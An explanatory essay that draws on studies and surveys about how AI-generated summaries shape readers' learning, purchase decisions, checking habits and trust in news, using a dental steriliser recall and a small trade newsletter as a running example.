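People who used a language model learned faster than those who searched the web but ended up with shallower knowledge (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*). The advice they then wrote contained fewer concrete facts and varied less from person to person, and they felt less invested in writing it. Other people rated the advice less informative and less trustworthy, and were less inclined to follow it. Some groups saw the same facts, so missing content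 may not fully explain the difference. People who search the web have to compare pages and decide what matters, and this effort probably helps them learn.

If the same applies to the steriliser recall, a manager who asks a chatbot about it might tell staff to "check the seals", while one who has read several pages might explain where the lot number is and what to do about a leak. But a manager with two minutes between patients won't read that much.

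AI summaries can also improve memory for facts. In an experiment with 193 people, those who read an AI-written summary of the Seattle General Strike answered more factual questions correctly, on average, than those who read a blog post about it. This doesn't contradict the results on web search, because answering questions about a text and writing advice are different tasks. A clear summary may prepare people better for answering questions than for writing advice.

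How people use the model also matters. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a study in which students who practised with questions from a language model retained 89% of the material, compared with 73% for those who didn't. Someone preparing for a professional exam could ask a chatbot to set questions on a trade article instead of summarising it. The questions would be less useful if the model got the article wrong, but the student could check them against the original.

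### Summaries and buying decisions

AI summaries can influence what people say they would buy. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa and colleagues (2025) showed people product reviews or AI summaries of them. People said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading the AI version and in 52.3% after reading the human-written text, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

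The choice of summaries explains much of this. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* reports that the experiment used summaries that made the original reviews sound more positive. People who read these summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the products, which included water filters, kettles and video doorbells. The experiment therefore shows that a change of tone can affect decisions, not that AI summaries generally increase sales. A summary that made a review sound worse would presumably have the opposite effect.

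The 60% hallucination rate in Live Science's headline comes from a separate test in which models answered questions, so it doesn't mean that 60% of the summaries contained made-up information.

A similar change in a trade report could be expensive. If a reviewer writes that a steriliser is "reliable once you have replaced the door seal" and the summary shortens this to "reliable", a practice may buy the machine without budgeting for the seal. Professional buyers usually compare several quotes and may ask colleagues, so one summary might influence them less than it influences someone choosing a kettle.

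People may not realise that a summary has influenced them. *First Impressions* (2026) studied shoppers who saw both AI summaries and user reviews. Most were sceptical of the summaries, ranked them below the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. But the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as shoppers ranked them that way, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful.

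Warnings that AI can make mistakes may therefore do little for people who are already sceptical. *First Impressions* suggests showing users afterwards which source had actually influenced them. This would be harder with a news briefing than in a shop, because the software rarely has a record of what the reader decided. The software could still ask readers for their first impression before displaying the original article, so that they could see whether the article changed their minds.

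### Whether readers check

A reader who opens the original can find a mistake in a summary before acting on it. In 2026 the Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they clicked through to news sources from chatbots, search engines and social media.

| | AI chatbots | Search engines | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all respondents who always or often click through | 4% | 19% | 17% |
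| Share of people who click through who do so for more detail | 51% | 59% | 60% |

The first row seems to show that chatbot users hardly ever check, but it includes people who don't use chatbots for news at all. Only 9% of respondents in these markets did. The rate among users is therefore roughly:

*4% ÷ 9% ≈ 44%*

Because the published figures are rounded, the true result could be between about 37% and 53%. The overall figure is low mainly because few people get news from chatbots. The figure ranges from 1% in Britain to 8% in South Korea, where chatbot use for news is above average.

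These are people's own estimates of their behaviour. Some may have forgotten how often they click on links, and others may have given the answer that sounds more responsible. Even people who click often may miss the link that would have exposed an error.

Chatbot users were more likely than search or social media users to say they clicked to verify the news or learn more about its source. But they may check only when something looks wrong. "Lot 50" looks as plausible as "lot 15", so a reader has no particular reason to open the newsletter. If the newsletter is for subscribers only, the link may lead to a payment page.

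A third of people who use chatbots for news said they had asked one to assess how reliable a news source was. That might help with a large newspaper whose record many people have written about. The chatbot may have little information about a small newsletter, and a favourable assessment of the newsletter wouldn't show whether the chatbot had summarised it correctly.

*Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* measured how summaries affected views in an experiment on a video-sharing site. Summaries that gave away a video's information reduced views of both science and humanities and history videos, because people treated the summary as a substitute for the video. Summaries meant to arouse curiosity increased views of the humanities and history videos but reduced views of the science videos, where they got in the way of people looking for information.

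A technical podcast is probably more like the science videos. If so, a good summary may keep people from listening to the episode, and a teaser may annoy them. A summary with links to the right moments in the recording might work better, since a listener could go straight to the engineer's comments about the glue.

### Who trusts AI for news

Only 20% of the Reuters Institute's respondents worldwide trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. But 44% of people who used chatbots trusted news from them, compared with 17% of those who didn't.

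The people most likely to see an AI summary are also more likely than others to believe it, though the survey can't show whether using chatbots makes people trust them or trusting them makes people use them. The institute suggests that trust matters more for chatbots than for social media, because people choose to ask a chatbot for news but often come across it on social media by chance.

People who place high trust in chatbots aren't necessarily careless, since they may have checked enough answers to decide that chatbots are usually right. Someone who uses a chatbot for its speed may also think it is accurate, so using it doesn't prove that they accept more errors in return. The institute's chapter doesn't report how much accuracy people would give up for convenience.

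### Telling AI summaries from human ones

Readers could check AI-written text more carefully, but only if they recognised it. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 69 people with machine-learning experience could recognise it. Most held or were studying for a doctorate, and all had used language models.

The researchers took 150 machine learning papers from before ChatGPT's release, so that the original abstracts were unlikely to contain AI writing. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, then wrote one new abstract from each full paper and another by rewriting the original abstract. Some participants learned the source of each version, while others had to guess.

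The people who guessed could not reliably tell the versions apart, though they were confident in their answers. If specialists can't recognise a small model's writing in their own field, readers of a trade newsletter probably can't recognise a stronger model's. But scientific abstracts follow a strict pattern that is easy to imitate. Subscribers who have read one columnist for years may notice when an imitation sounds wrong.

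Participants gave the highest ratings to abstracts that a person had written and the model had edited, and the lowest to those the model had written from the full paper. They also tended to rate abstracts higher when they thought a person had written them. Readers may therefore trust a faulty AI summary because it sounds human, or doubt a careful editor whose prose sounds like a chatbot's.

A label tells readers that a summary was made with AI, but it can make them trust the publisher less. Akpinar and colleagues cite 13 experiments in which people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI consistently lost trust. This puts an honest small publisher at a disadvantage, because a competitor that hides its use of AI may seem more trustworthy.

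### Blame and small publishers

Readers may lose trust in a newsletter when an AI answer that names it contains mistakes. In the British survey cited by the EBU, 42% of adults said they would.

More people can see an AI error attributed to a small publisher than read the publisher's own work. Suppose the dental newsletter has 2,000 subscribers and printed the right lot number, but 5,000 people read an AI answer with the wrong lot number, 50, attributed to the newsletter. If all 5,000 discovered the mistake and 42% reacted as the survey respondents said they would, 2,100 people would trust the newsletter less, which is more than its total number of subscribers.

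The real number would probably be much smaller. Many people wouldn't notice the newsletter's name, and most would never learn that the number was wrong. People may also act differently from how they say they would in a survey. But those who did find out might be the people whose opinion matters most, such as staff at a practice that ignored its lot 15 seals and then had a leak.

An established reputation gives a publication some protection when a chatbot misreports it. A subscriber who has read 200 accurate reports in a newsletter will probably suspect the chatbot when it credits the newsletter with an odd claim. Someone who first hears of the newsletter in that answer has only the mistake to judge it by. National broadcasters rarely have this problem, because most of their audience already has an opinion of them.

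The publisher may also struggle to respond. It can't see chatbots' answers, and a correction in the newsletter reaches only subscribers, who already had the right number. The editor could put a short, free version of each safety notice online, with the lot number in the first sentence, so that non-subscribers who click the link can check it. That would give away the most valuable part of the report, but a reader with a faulty steriliser needs it before deciding whether to subscribe.
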